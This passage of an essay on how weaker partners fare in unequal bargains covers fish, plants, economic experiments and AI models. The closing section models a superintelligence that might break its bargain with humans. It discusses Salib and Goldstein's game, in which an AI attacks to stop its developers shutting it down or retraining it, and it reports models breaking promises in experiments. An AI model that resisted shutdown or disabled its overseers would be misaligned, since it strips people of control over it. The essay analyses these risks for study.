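which is largest when h = e^(−(1 + 1/c)). When c is 1, the best h is about 0.14, and the client gains 0.59 from the visit. A stronger temptation leads to more harm, but the client gains at least 0.26 however large c is. This protection doesn't require the two fish ever to meet again, because the client can respond while the visit is still going on.

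The result depends on how freely the client can leave. *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2008) describes the cleaner's power over when a visit ends with a number s, which runs from 0, where the client leaves when it likes, to 1, where the cleaner decides. In between, the client struggles free only when its loss from staying another moment would reach s / (1 − s) times the cleaner's gain. The table applies this rule to a single visit with k = c = 1.

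| Cleaner's power (s) | Harm per unit of time (h) | Length of visit | Client's payoff | Cleaner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.4 | −0.11 | 1.62 |
| 0.4 | 1.51 | 1.2 | −1.11 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 or more | No limit | The client can't leave | No lower limit | No upper limit |

The client starts to lose from the encounter when s is about 0.28, or only 0.17 if a bite is worth twice as much to the cleaner as it costs the client. A weaker party can therefore keep much of its freedom to leave and still lose from dealing with the stronger one.

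One reef fish seems to be in this position. *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, a later review by Bshary and Noë, discusses a pufferfish that swims too poorly to get away quickly. Clients jolt when a cleaner bites them, and these pufferfish jolted in every encounter with an adult cleaner, at almost every touch. They try to avoid adult cleaners but sometimes come within reach by accident.

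### When another cleaner is nearby

A client with somewhere better to go will leave sooner. If it could gain w per unit of time elsewhere, it leaves when e^(−t) − h falls to w. With c still at 1, raising w from 0 to 0.2 cuts the cleaner's best choice of h from 0.14 to 0.08. If w is 0.37 or more, the cleaner does best not to harm the client at all.

In Johnstone and Bshary's 2008 model, the value of leaving depends on how long each side takes to find a replacement. When clients are scarce, a client soon finds another cleaner, while an abandoned cleaner waits longer for its next meal. Exploitation falls as clients become scarcer, and can stop.

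In a field experiment, Triki and colleagues removed almost half the cleaners from a reef, which should have let the rest bite more often. The remaining cleaners did spend more of their encounters on clients that could go elsewhere, but they didn't bite more. They may have been eating well and had less to gain from an extra bite. *The interplay between satiation and temptation* (2025) supports this explanation. Well-fed cleaners cooperated more in the field and in three experiments with live clients, although in a further test they did so only when the temptation to cheat was low.

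The clients may still have suffered, since fewer cleaners means fewer visits and more parasites. The result also may not carry over to a stronger party such as a ruler, who can usually find a use for more money, because a cleaner can eat only so much mucus.

### Clients that can leave and clients that can't

Some client species, which Bshary and Noë call choosy clients, range over several cleaners' territories. Others, which they call residents, have access to only one. When a choosy client and a resident arrived together, the cleaner served the choosy client first in 65 of 66 cases. Cleaners also abandoned a resident for a choosy client 51 times, and did the reverse only once.

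Better meals alone don't explain why cleaner fish serve choosy clients first. In an aquarium, experimenters offered cleaners two plates with equal amounts of food and withdrew one if the cleaner fed from the other first. After 15 trials, the typical cleaner chose the withdrawable plate first about 80% of the time.

Choosy clients do switch cleaners after being bitten. In one study, long-nosed parrotfish returned to the same cleaner for their next inspection in 65% of cases when the last inspection had ended without a bite. After a bite, they went to a different cleaner about 90% of the time.

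Bshary and Noë report no significant difference in how often cleaners bite residents and choosy clients of similar size, though we might expect cleaners to bite residents more. Residents often respond to a bite by chasing the cleaner. Both fish spend time and energy on the chase, and the cleaner usually doesn't bite that client in their next encounter. Chasing punishes the cleaner, but choosy clients get about as much protection by leaving, and they also get faster service.

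*Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2005) tested both responses on 24 captive cleaner fish. The fish ate from plastic plates that held prawn and a mixture containing fish flakes. They strongly preferred the prawn, which at first made up 91% of the items they ate. Whenever a fish ate prawn, the plate moved away from it in one group of eight and chased it in another. The remaining eight could eat what they liked.

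After six training trials, the cleaners in the first two groups ate significantly less prawn, even from a plate that no longer responded, while the last group ate only prawn. The experiment shows that withdrawal alone, in the form of fleeing, can change a cleaner's behaviour. It does not show that punishment alone can, because the chasing plate also disappeared for two hours after the second piece of prawn.

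Other clients may also be watching the cleaner. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Bshary and Grutter used two plates and removed both if the cleaner ate prawn from the first. In a typical run of 20 trials, a cleaner ate no prawn from the first plate seven times, compared with once or twice when the second plate stayed regardless. On the reef, cleaners bit less when choosy clients were nearby, but nearby residents had no clear effect.

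Visiting a cleaner in a group doesn't protect clients that can't leave individually. Bshary and Noë describe two choosy species that sometimes visit cleaners in large schools. Fish in a school jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds, compared with about five times when the same species came alone. A likely reason is that each fish stays as long as the school does, even after a bite. A guild whose members had to keep trading until everyone agreed to leave might have the same problem.

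### Why the end of a visit is safer

Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, found that cleaner fish become more cooperative during a client's visit. This is the opposite of a prisoner's dilemma of known length, where cooperation breaks down from the last round backward. As the parasites run out, the client has less reason to put up with bites, so the cleaner has to bite less.

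A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a client's benefit from cleaning starts somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and falls by 1 per unit of time. The client stays while the benefit exceeds the harm h, but the cleaner can't see how much the client needs cleaning. At time t, a share 1 − t − h of all clients would still be there. The cleaner does best by maximising h(1 − t − h), which gives h = (1 − t) / 2, so the harm starts at 1/2 and falls steadily to zero.

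Pessina and colleagues filmed two species of cleaner fish. In the common cleaner wrasse, which keeps a territory, the time between the first and second bites was 38% longer than the time before the first. In a roving species that clients can't easily find or avoid, it was 89% longer. In laboratory tests with 12 fish of each species, the fish also showed more restraint after the first bite. Both species became more cooperative during a visit, but the roving species cheats more on average, so future meetings still seem to matter.

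The difference from the prisoner's dilemma is that the client decides when the last round comes, and a bite can bring it forward.

### Why predators and cleaners spare each other

About 15% of client species hunt fish the size of a cleaner. Cleaners almost never bite these predators, whether or not the predators have other cleaners to visit. So clients that can retaliate seem to get better service than clients that can only leave.

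The predator is stronger than the cleaner, which cannot punish it. In 1971 Robert Trivers suggested that predators do not eat cleaners because a cleaner will remove parasites many times if left alive but would make only one small meal. A predator can eat a cleaner but cannot take its service by force, just as Leeson's caravans could rob a village but could not take ivory that nobody had collected.

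The argument is strongest for a predator that lives near only one cleaner, since a replacement may take months to arrive. Noë thinks that predators with several cleaners in range could gain by eating some of them. Bshary doubts that a predator could judge how many cleaners it can spare. In hundreds of cleaning visits, he never saw a predator try to eat the cleaner. He did see predators eat two cleaners, a wrasse and a shrimp, but this happened outside cleaning visits, when both were behaving like ordinary prey.

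Other researchers have found some evidence that predators do eat cleaners in certain circumstances. Predators may usually leave cleaners alone because cleaners are hard to catch, rather than because future cleaning is valuable.

### Soybeans and their bacteria

Legumes such as soybeans feed bacteria called rhizobia, which live in small swellings, or nodules, on the plants' roots. In return, the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. This takes energy that they could use to reproduce, and since one plant usually hosts several strains, a strain that stopped providing nitrogen could still benefit from the nitrogen the others provide.

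In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues tested what happens to bacteria that supply their host plant with no nitrogen. They replaced the air around a normal strain with argon and oxygen, so that it had no nitrogen to fix, treating whole plants, half of a plant's roots, or single nodules. The treatment cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half, and measurements suggested that the plant might be restricting their oxygen.

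The tests on half-roots and single nodules are more informative than those on whole plants, because a whole plant without nitrogen grows badly and all its bacteria may suffer with it. When only some nodules stop supplying nitrogen, the plant can still get it from the rest.

If a legume halves the number of offspring that cheating bacteria leave in its root nodules, it deters cheating unless the energy they save would otherwise let them at least double that number. Biologists call this a sanction, but it may be closer to withholding a benefit than to punishing. A nodule provides food and shelter, so even bacteria that get less support from the plant may leave more descendants there than they would in the soil.

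### Plants and root fungi

Plants and root fungi can each have several partners. The fungi supply phosphorus and other nutrients in exchange for carbon from the plant's photosynthesis. In 2011 Toby Kiers and colleagues grew barrel medic, a small legume, with three species of fungus, traced the carbon, and found that more of it went to the species that supplied more phosphorus.

Experiments with roots growing in divided dishes tested each partner separately. When one patch of fungus had more phosphorus to offer, the roots sent it more carbon. When one set of roots had more sugar, the more cooperative fungus sent those roots more phosphorus. Neither partner could easily exploit the other by supplying less, because the other could shift its trade elsewhere.

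However, such trade may last even without partner choice. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) modelled one plant and one fungus that could not choose other partners. In their model, the partnership could remain stable because each partner's success affected the other's, although in some cases it ended in extinction or went through periods of parasitism.

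A partner may also do better by limiting the other's alternatives. In the model in *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016), an organism can gain by making it harder for its partner to obtain a resource directly, because its own supply then becomes more valuable. This can sustain cooperation that would otherwise collapse, and the restricted partner may end up better or worse off. In human bargains, the stronger party can do the same by making it harder for the weaker party to leave.

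### Sanction or by-product?

Biologists disagree about whether plants evolved these responses to deter cheats. *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?* (Pierce, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010) uses the economics of employment contracts to compare two explanations. The first is host sanctions, in which plants have evolved to punish cheats even though doing so somewhat lowers their own fitness. The second is partner fidelity feedback, in which a partner that helps the plant benefits automatically because a healthier plant has more to give back.

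Pierce and colleagues found that sanctions were unlikely to evolve from scratch in their model. They also argued that published data on legumes and yuccas fitted feedback better than sanctions. Yuccas drop fruits that contain too many larvae of the moths that pollinate them. Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) reported that a plant may respond to a cheat as it would to "any other environmental setback, such as infertile soil". In a 2013 review, Megan Frederickson concluded that cheats are too uncommon in these partnerships to explain why plants evolved such responses.

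Experiments on legumes haven't settled the matter. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) found that plants selected good bacteria early on, but found no sign that the plants later rewarded these bacteria with larger nodules. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand*, a 2023 review, cites several studies in which mutant bacteria that couldn't fix nitrogen did not necessarily reproduce less.

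Cheats can also hide among cooperators. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* reports an experiment in which about 40% of nodules contained both normal bacteria and mutants that couldn't fix nitrogen. Within those nodules, the mutants did better. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026) found that peas act against whole nodules and not single cells, so a poor strain may escape by sharing a nodule with a good one.

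Annet Westhoek and colleagues found in 2021 that peas cut off a mediocre strain when a better one was present, but not when the mediocre strain was the best available. This looks like partner choice, and it shows that a supplier's position can worsen without any change in its own behaviour.

Fertiliser can have a similar effect. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) compared mutants that couldn't fix nitrogen, normal bacteria in an argon atmosphere, and normal bacteria whose host received large amounts of nitrogen. All three treatments caused nodule changes that looked like sanctions. The plants also showed signs of an active defence response, which suggests that a shortage of resources wasn't the only cause. But the response also affected bacteria that could fix nitrogen when their host already had plenty, which is hard to explain as punishment for cheating.

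The evidence that plants often treat poor suppliers worse is stronger than the evidence for any account of how this began. A response that evolved for other reasons may even be more dependable for a weaker party, since nobody has to accept a loss just to punish a cheat. But a stronger party that acts in the same way will drop an honest supplier as soon as it has a source that requires less in return. For example, fertiliser raises the plant's p, its payoff without the bacteria.

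### Selection is not foresight

A partner that can't adapt quickly may sometimes get better terms because of it. In 2003 Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann asked what happens when two partner species evolve at different speeds. Suppose a member of one species and a member of the other have 3 units to share, and each demands either 1 or 2. If both demand 2, they get nothing, so demanding 2 is better only if more than half of the other species demands 1.

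If 70% of each species demands 2 units at first, demanding 1 is more successful and becomes more common in both. The faster-evolving species is the first in which most members demand 1, and from then on members of the slower species do better by demanding 2. The slower species ends up with 2 units and the faster one with 1. Bergstrom and Lachmann called this the Red King effect.

Slow evolution works here like a commitment, because the faster species adapts to demands that the slower one has not had time to change. But if 70% of each species demands 1 at first, the faster species becomes greedy first and wins. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (2015) adds that such models assume equal payoffs, whereas nearly all well-documented partnerships are very unequal and the host can in principle set the rules. Slow evolution is therefore not a reliable advantage for the weaker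 party.

Having other partners protects the weaker party better, if it can leave and take with it whatever the stronger party wants. The parrotfish can do this, but the pufferfish and the villagers in the caravan's path cannot.

Even the parrotfish's safety depends on its partner having had many chances to learn. Natural selection favours behaviour that worked for earlier generations, and a cleaner learns from thousands of encounters what happens when it bites. A stronger party considering one very large breach has no such experience, so its restraint depends on whether it foresees the loss. If it does, it may keep the bargain, or it may remove the weaker party's alternatives before breaking it.

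## How people and AI models treat partners who cannot retaliate

People, unlike cleaner fish, can foresee how a breach will hurt them, and many also dislike treating others unfairly. Laboratory experiments can help separate these motives, because experimenters can change how the weaker player can respond to an unfair offer without changing the rest of the game.

Many of the experiments build on the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced to the laboratory in a 1982 article. A proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If he refuses, both get nothing, as if they had never met, so refusing is a form of withholding rather than punishment. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*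 (Güth and Kocher, 2013) puts the average offer at 40–50% of the money. Responders nearly always accept such offers, but they usually refuse offers far below 20%.

### Partners who have no say

In a dictator game, the second player has to take whatever the first player, the dictator, gives. In 2011, Christoph Engel pooled results from 616 versions of the game and found that dictators gave away 28% on average and that 36% of them gave nothing.

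Even these figures may overstate how generous people are when they have nothing to fear. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues ran a version in which nobody, including the experimenter, could tell what a particular person had decided. It produced by far the largest number of selfish offers in any of their treatments. They concluded that generosity in these games depends mainly on what people expect from others, not on a personal preference for equality.

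Powerless people also do worse when the person making the decision has to satisfy someone else. In a 1998 experiment by Güth and Eric van Damme, a proposer divided money among three players, only one of whom could reject the offer. Güth and Kocher report that neither the proposer nor the player with the veto seemed to care much about the third player, although a later experiment run through a newspaper found some concern. A weak party may therefore have reason to worry when two stronger ones negotiate without it.

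### Partners with a weak veto

*Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) gradually weakens the responder's veto. After a refusal, each player still gets a fraction λ of the share the proposer suggested for them. The game is an ultimatum game when λ is 0 and a dictator game when λ is 1. The fraction λ has much the same role as p in the running example, because it determines what the stronger party keeps when the weaker one refuses.

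In *Why do people veto?*, Güth and Kovács (2000) used this design with 80 participants in Hungary. Each proposer had 3,000 forints, about $12, to divide, and chose an offer for each of four values of λ. The table gives the average offers in the first of two rounds; those in the second were almost identical.

| After a refusal, both players keep | Average offer | What a proposer who offers nothing keeps if refused |
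|---|---|---|
| nothing (λ = 0) | 36% | 0 |
| a third (λ = 1/3) | 28% | 1,000 |
| two-thirds (λ = 2/3) | 25% | 2,000 |
| everything, so there is no veto (λ = 1) | 12% | 3,000 |

Proposers clearly gave less when a refusal would hurt them less. But fear of refusal can't fully explain the offers at λ = 2/3. A proposer who offers 750, a quarter of the money, keeps 2,250 if the responder accepts and 1,500 if he refuses. Offering nothing brings at least 2,000, so offering 750 earns more on average only if responders accept it more than two-thirds of the time. Most of the responders who were willing to pay for this veto would have refused 750, since the lowest offer they would accept averaged 1,317. The proposers were either being fair or misjudging the responders.

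Responders had to buy their veto, and those who failed to get one played the dictator game. On average, they expected a dictator to give them 34% in the first round, almost three times the actual figure. They also offered less for a strong veto (381 forints) than for a weak one (613). Güth and Kovács suggested that responders knew they would use a strong veto against a low offer and might have disliked the waste this would cause.

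The responder's own loss from a refusal also matters. In *What limits escalation?*, Fellner and Güth (2003) measured the power of a threat by dividing the other side's loss by one's own. In their game, a refusal leaves the proposer with a fraction λ of her share and the responder with 1 − λ of his. Suppose the proposer offers 20 out of 100. If λ is 0.2, a refusal costs her 64 and him 4, but if λ is 0.8, it costs each of them 16. Proposers became greedier when λ was high. Responders took some account of the power of their threat but still punished greed heavily even when it was expensive.

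In *From Ultimatum Bargaining to Dictatorship*, Güth and Huck (1997) had every participant play four games. Offers were most generous when a refusal cancelled only the proposer's payoff, less generous in the ultimatum game, lower still in the dictator game, and lowest when a refusal cancelled only the responder's share. Similarly, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found in 1995 that when a refusal could no longer affect the proposer, the proportion of games that ended as selfish players would end them rose from about 30% to nearly 100%.

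These results support two of the earlier checks, since the weaker player did best when refusing cost him little and the stronger player a lot. Oddly, the responder who could turn down only his own share came last in Güth and Huck's ranking. He got less than the recipient in a dictator game, even though he had slightly more choice.

### When no power is better than a little

Suleiman also found, oddly, that proposers gave more to responders who had no veto than to those whose refusal would have cost both sides only a fifth of their shares. According to Güth and Kovács, a strong veto raised offers by about 50% compared with a weak one or none.

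In one experiment from a 2000 article subtitled "Sometimes it pays to be powerless", Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt had people divide 100 chips that were worth twice as much to the divider as to the recipient. When the recipient knew this and could refuse the offer, people often gave him twice as many chips as they kept, which made the payments equal. When he could refuse but didn't know, they gave him fewer. But when he couldn't refuse, they took much less advantage of his ignorance.

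In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Michel Handgraaf and colleagues found that people offered recipients less as the recipients became weaker, but offers rose again once recipients had no power at all. Facing a powerless recipient changed how people saw the situation and made them feel responsible for the other person. Recipients didn't expect this and preferred having more power to having less, particularly when having less meant having none.

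A possible explanation is that even a weak veto makes the stronger player see the exchange as a contest and consider what he can get away with. Without the veto, he may think about what he owes to someone in his care. Hume thought our humanity would oblige us to treat powerless creatures gently, and these experiments give his claim some support.

However, the effect doesn't always appear. Offers in the Hungarian experiment fell at every step and were lowest for responders with no veto. Güth and Kovács mention two possible reasons. The responders already had 1,500 forints, so they weren't poor, and proposers may have felt less responsible for people who could have bought a veto and hadn't. The neglected third player in Güth and van Damme's experiment didn't benefit from being powerless either.

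In Suleiman's experiment, the weaker party did better with no veto than with a very weak one, but did best with a strong veto, so the result does not favour giving up real power. A weaker party whose refusal would barely inconvenience the stronger one might do better to appeal to the stronger party's sense of responsibility, if it has one, than to threaten it.

### Telling fair people from careful ones

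Averages can hide large differences between people. In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining* (van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf, 2004), 183 students first chose between combinations of payoffs for themselves and a stranger. Of the 160 who could be classified, 89 were "prosocials", who mostly preferred equal shares and a large total, and 71 were "proselfs", who mostly wanted more for themselves or a bigger lead over the other person. Each student then proposed how to split 100 chips, worth about $4 in total, with someone whose refusal would cancel either the whole payment or only 10% of it.

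| Average number of chips offered | A refusal cancels everything | A refusal cancels 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocials | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Proselfs | 45.8 | 31.7 |

The small drop among prosocials was not statistically significant. Proselfs cut their offers by almost a third, and they expected the recipients to be dissatisfied and quite likely to refuse. In a separate experiment with 108 students, proselfs also offered fewer chips when the recipient couldn't tell that the chips were worth more to the proposer, while prosocials again changed their offers very little.

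The two groups made almost the same offers when a refusal would cancel the whole deal. A weaker party therefore learns little about a partner's character from being treated well while it can still withhold something valuable, and it finds out which kind of partner it has only after it loses that power.

### Repeated trust and the last round

Researchers can also distinguish fairness from calculation by telling players which round is last, because only a fair-minded player still has a reason to cooperate in that round.

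Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt ran a lending version of the trust game in 1988. A borrower met a different lender in each of eight rounds, and later lenders could see what he had done. A lender earned 10 by not lending, 40 if the borrower repaid, and −100 if he defaulted. An ordinary borrower earned 10 without a loan, 60 by repaying and 150 by defaulting. With a one-in-three chance, the experimenters instead gave the borrower payoffs that made repaying the better choice in every round.

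An ordinary borrower who defaults gains 90 but loses 50 for each later loan he would otherwise have received. Only the prospect of at least two more loans deters him. In the last round, a lender should lend only if she thinks the chance of repayment is at least 79%.

Lenders made loans in most of the early rounds and became more cautious towards the end, when ordinary borrowers defaulted more often. The theory of reputation predicts roughly this pattern, but lenders trusted borrowers somewhat more than it implied. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders expected about 17% of ordinary borrowers to repay even when defaulting paid better. On this estimate, most ordinary borrowers who repaid did so out of self-interest, and only a minority out of fairness.

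Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim compared trust games of exactly five rounds with games that had no fixed end but an 80% chance of continuing after each round. In the five-round games, experienced players trusted each other less as the end approached. In a 2006 article, they reported that people tended to trust a new partner more after a long relationship than after a short one, even though chance had determined how long each relationship lasted. This is hard to explain as pure calculation, because the length of the last relationship gives no information about the next partner.

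### Partners who can only leave

In 2004 Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr published an experiment in which seven employers and ten workers traded for 15 periods. An employer paid a wage first, and the worker then chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort was worth 10 to the employer, while the highest level cost the worker 18. Nobody could enforce a promise to work hard, so an employer who felt cheated could only respond by hiring someone else next time.

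When employers could recognise workers and make offers to the same person again, many pairs formed long relationships, and workers supplied roughly twice as much effort as when identities changed every period. Employers typically paid good workers well and dropped those who shirked. Suppose a worker earns a wage of 60 and supplies effort that costs him 12, leaving him 48. Shirking saves him 12 this period, but if he then loses his job, he gets only 5 a period, so each period without work costs him 43.

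Workers put in less effort in the final period, when employers had nothing left to withhold, although some still did more than the minimum. This suggests that much of their earlier effort was meant to keep the job.

The experiment is good evidence that withholding can work without punishment, but its conditions were favourable. At least three workers were always without a job, so an employer could easily replace a shirker, while a dismissed worker might struggle to find another good employer. Competition can have similar effects in the ultimatum game, where a lone responder gets nearly all the money when several proposers compete, and a proposer does much better when several responders compete. Unlike these employers, a village that depends on one caravan for its food cannot do without its partner.

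### Unequal power to punish

Groups that mix strong and weak punishers can cooperate about as well as groups with equal power. Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace found this in a 2010 experiment in which group members could contribute to a shared fund and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some groups, certain players could reduce earnings by more than others could for the same price. These groups cooperated about as well as equal groups with the same average punishment strength. If punishment were essential to cooperation, the unequal groups should have done badly. Their strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, but punished more and earned more.

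Someone in the group could still punish effectively, which encouraged contributions that benefited everyone, so the result doesn't show that the weak players could have protected themselves. A weaker party facing a single strong partner has no one else to punish defection.

In 2015, Jonathan Bone and colleagues paired strong and weak punishers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who had defected was most likely to start cooperating if the partner had cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made the defector more likely to defect again and retaliate. A weaker party may therefore lose little by being unable to punish, provided it can still stop cooperating. It always can in a prisoner's dilemma, and doing so hurts the stronger player as much as it would hurt an equal.

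Players can also differ in what they have to lose. Oliver Hauser and colleagues studied such differences in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), using theory and an experiment. Suppose two players have 10 between them and can each put their money into a fund that is then shared equally. The fund multiplies the productive player's money by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3. If either breaks the arrangement, both keep their own money from then on. The table shows how patient the players must be for full cooperation to last.

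| Productive player's money | Other player's money | Total if both contribute everything | Lowest δ at which both keep contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 18.4 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 3 | 17.2 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 16.0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 7 | 14.8 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 9 | 13.6 | Cooperation fails at every δ |

In the last row, the richer player gets 6.8 from the arrangement but would have 9 without it, which is the same problem as when p is above x. Moderate inequality can help if the player who has more also produces more, because both players then have good reason to continue. Hauser and colleagues also found in their experiment that groups did best when the more productive people had more money, and that cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive people had more.

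Weaker parties are in danger when their partner is rich and gains little from their contribution. Being poor and unable to punish is less of a problem if that contribution is valuable.

### People playing against an AI

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. A player who defected first therefore gained 7 in that round but, if both players defected from then on, lost 13 per round over an average of four more rounds, or 52 in total.

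Despite this, people cooperated with the AI in only 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The main obstacle seems to have been uncertainty about what the partner would do, not the temptation to cheat.

When people could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person. They also appeared less likely to make their cooperation with the AI conditional on its behavior. The most common strategy against people was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the AI, with an estimated share of 40%, compared with 15% against people. These estimates are uncertain because defection was rare, which left few chances to see how people would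 respond to it.

People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. A stronger party that knew this might reasonably discount a threat to stop cooperating. The AI rarely defected first, but after a partner defected, it withheld cooperation for longer than people did.

The AI in this experiment could stop cooperating as easily as its human partner, so neither side was weaker. The results therefore don't show how people would treat an AI that could not retaliate, or how an AI would treat people who could not.

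### AI models playing each other

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four games where cooperation benefits everyone but each player is tempted to defect. They told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

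| Conditions | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7% |
| Changing partners, with information about their past play | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator to whom players can hand their decisions | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

The newer models nearly always defected in single rounds, with or without extended reasoning, whereas many people in dictator games share money when they have no selfish reason to. Most of the models' explanations referred to their own payoffs, so they probably cooperated in repeated games at least partly out of calculation. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, repeated play achieved 99% of the possible gain. Selection favoured models that cooperated with partners who would respond to a breach.

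One of the four games was a trust game. If the investor trusts her partner, they each get 10 if he honours that trust, but he gets 20 if he cheats. If she stays out and he would have cheated, both get 4. If she responds to cheating by withdrawing permanently, he does at least as well by staying honest when δ is at least 0.625, and the experiment used 0.8. The averages above combine all four games, so they don't show how well the models treated a partner in the investor's position.

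*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) varied how much each player needed the other. Two copies of the same model moved across a board and paid for each square with coloured chips. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone but the other couldn't. The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises.

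Without a contract, the six models broke an average of 32% of their promises across all the boards, from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. On the unequal boards, no model found an arrangement that left both players better off than they would have been alone. A contract that automatically enforced promises to pay for particular squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% without significantly changing the stronger player's.

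The stronger models may simply have bargained badly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot opportunities and fell back on balanced terms. When contracts covered points instead of squares, the terms were often very one-sided, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands gained 7.4 points on average. Weaker parties might therefore do worse against a more capable model that exploits its position better.

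These experiments vary how often players meet, what they can enforce and how much they depend on each other, but none varies only the partner's power to retaliate. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues came close in 2024, when they had earlier ChatGPT models play both dictator and ultimatum games and found that the models' choices were often more generous than the typical human's. But those were single games, so they don't show how a model treats a long-term partner who is gradually losing the power to respond. A direct test could raise Suleiman's λ during a repeated game without telling the model that fairness was being studied.

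### How far the results carry over

Most of the stakes in these experiments were small. People can easily afford to lose $4 or $12 to express anger at an unfair offer, or to give some of it away to feel generous. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in Indian villages with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest of which was a very large sum for the villagers. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share, and at the highest stakes responders almost never refused. Both changes would hurt the weaker party in a high-stakes bargain.

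Participants also bring norms into the laboratory. When people receive money by chance, an equal split seems natural. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which people bought their roles at auction. Proposers paid about twice as much as responders and tended to offer about a third of the money instead of half. In other experiments, proposers who had earned their role by doing well in a quiz also shared less equally. A ruler or company that believes it has earned its position may likewise feel entitled to more. Norms also vary between societies, and the Machiguenga of Peru made lower offers than people in most Western experiments.

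Nearly all the strong players who showed fairness were humans dealing with other humans. Chimpanzees that played a version of the ultimatum game behaved much more like the selfish players of economic theory. The models in *CoopEval* were trained on human writing, but instructing them to maximise their own points removed most signs of generosity in single rounds. The fairness that humans showed out of self-interest may carry over to any stronger party that can foresee its losses, but whether their generosity does depends on what that party cares about.

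## What a superintelligence would lose if humans stopped trading

Humans would need no leverage over a superintelligence that cared about them. But an AI that cared only about its own goals, and was too strong for anyone to punish, would keep a bargain only if p, its payoff after a breach, were low enough. In the running example, human cooperation creates 10 each round, of which the AI gets 4, and the bargain holds at δ = 0.9 only if p is at most 3.33.

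For such an AI, p consists mainly of what its own machines would produce in place of human workers and what it could do with the land, energy and materials that people use now. Nobody can measure either part for a system that doesn't exist yet, so any estimate has to come from models and depends heavily on their assumptions.

### Peace through many small trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company will want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will want to prevent that. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently.

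| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would help, because whatever the AI gains from the right, humans lose. The AI would expect humans to withdraw it as soon as they could.

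One article proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, a party that takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets 5, while an honest exchange gives each side 3. If a court awards damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the bargain. An attack would end this trade. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful attack. In a smaller example in the article's appendix, a surprise attack is worth 10 and each round of trade is worth 4, so three rounds are worth more than an attack.

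These totals ignore discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but for most discount factors no number of trades would be enough. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a present value of 3 / (1 − δ), which is 30 at δ = 0.9 and reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994.

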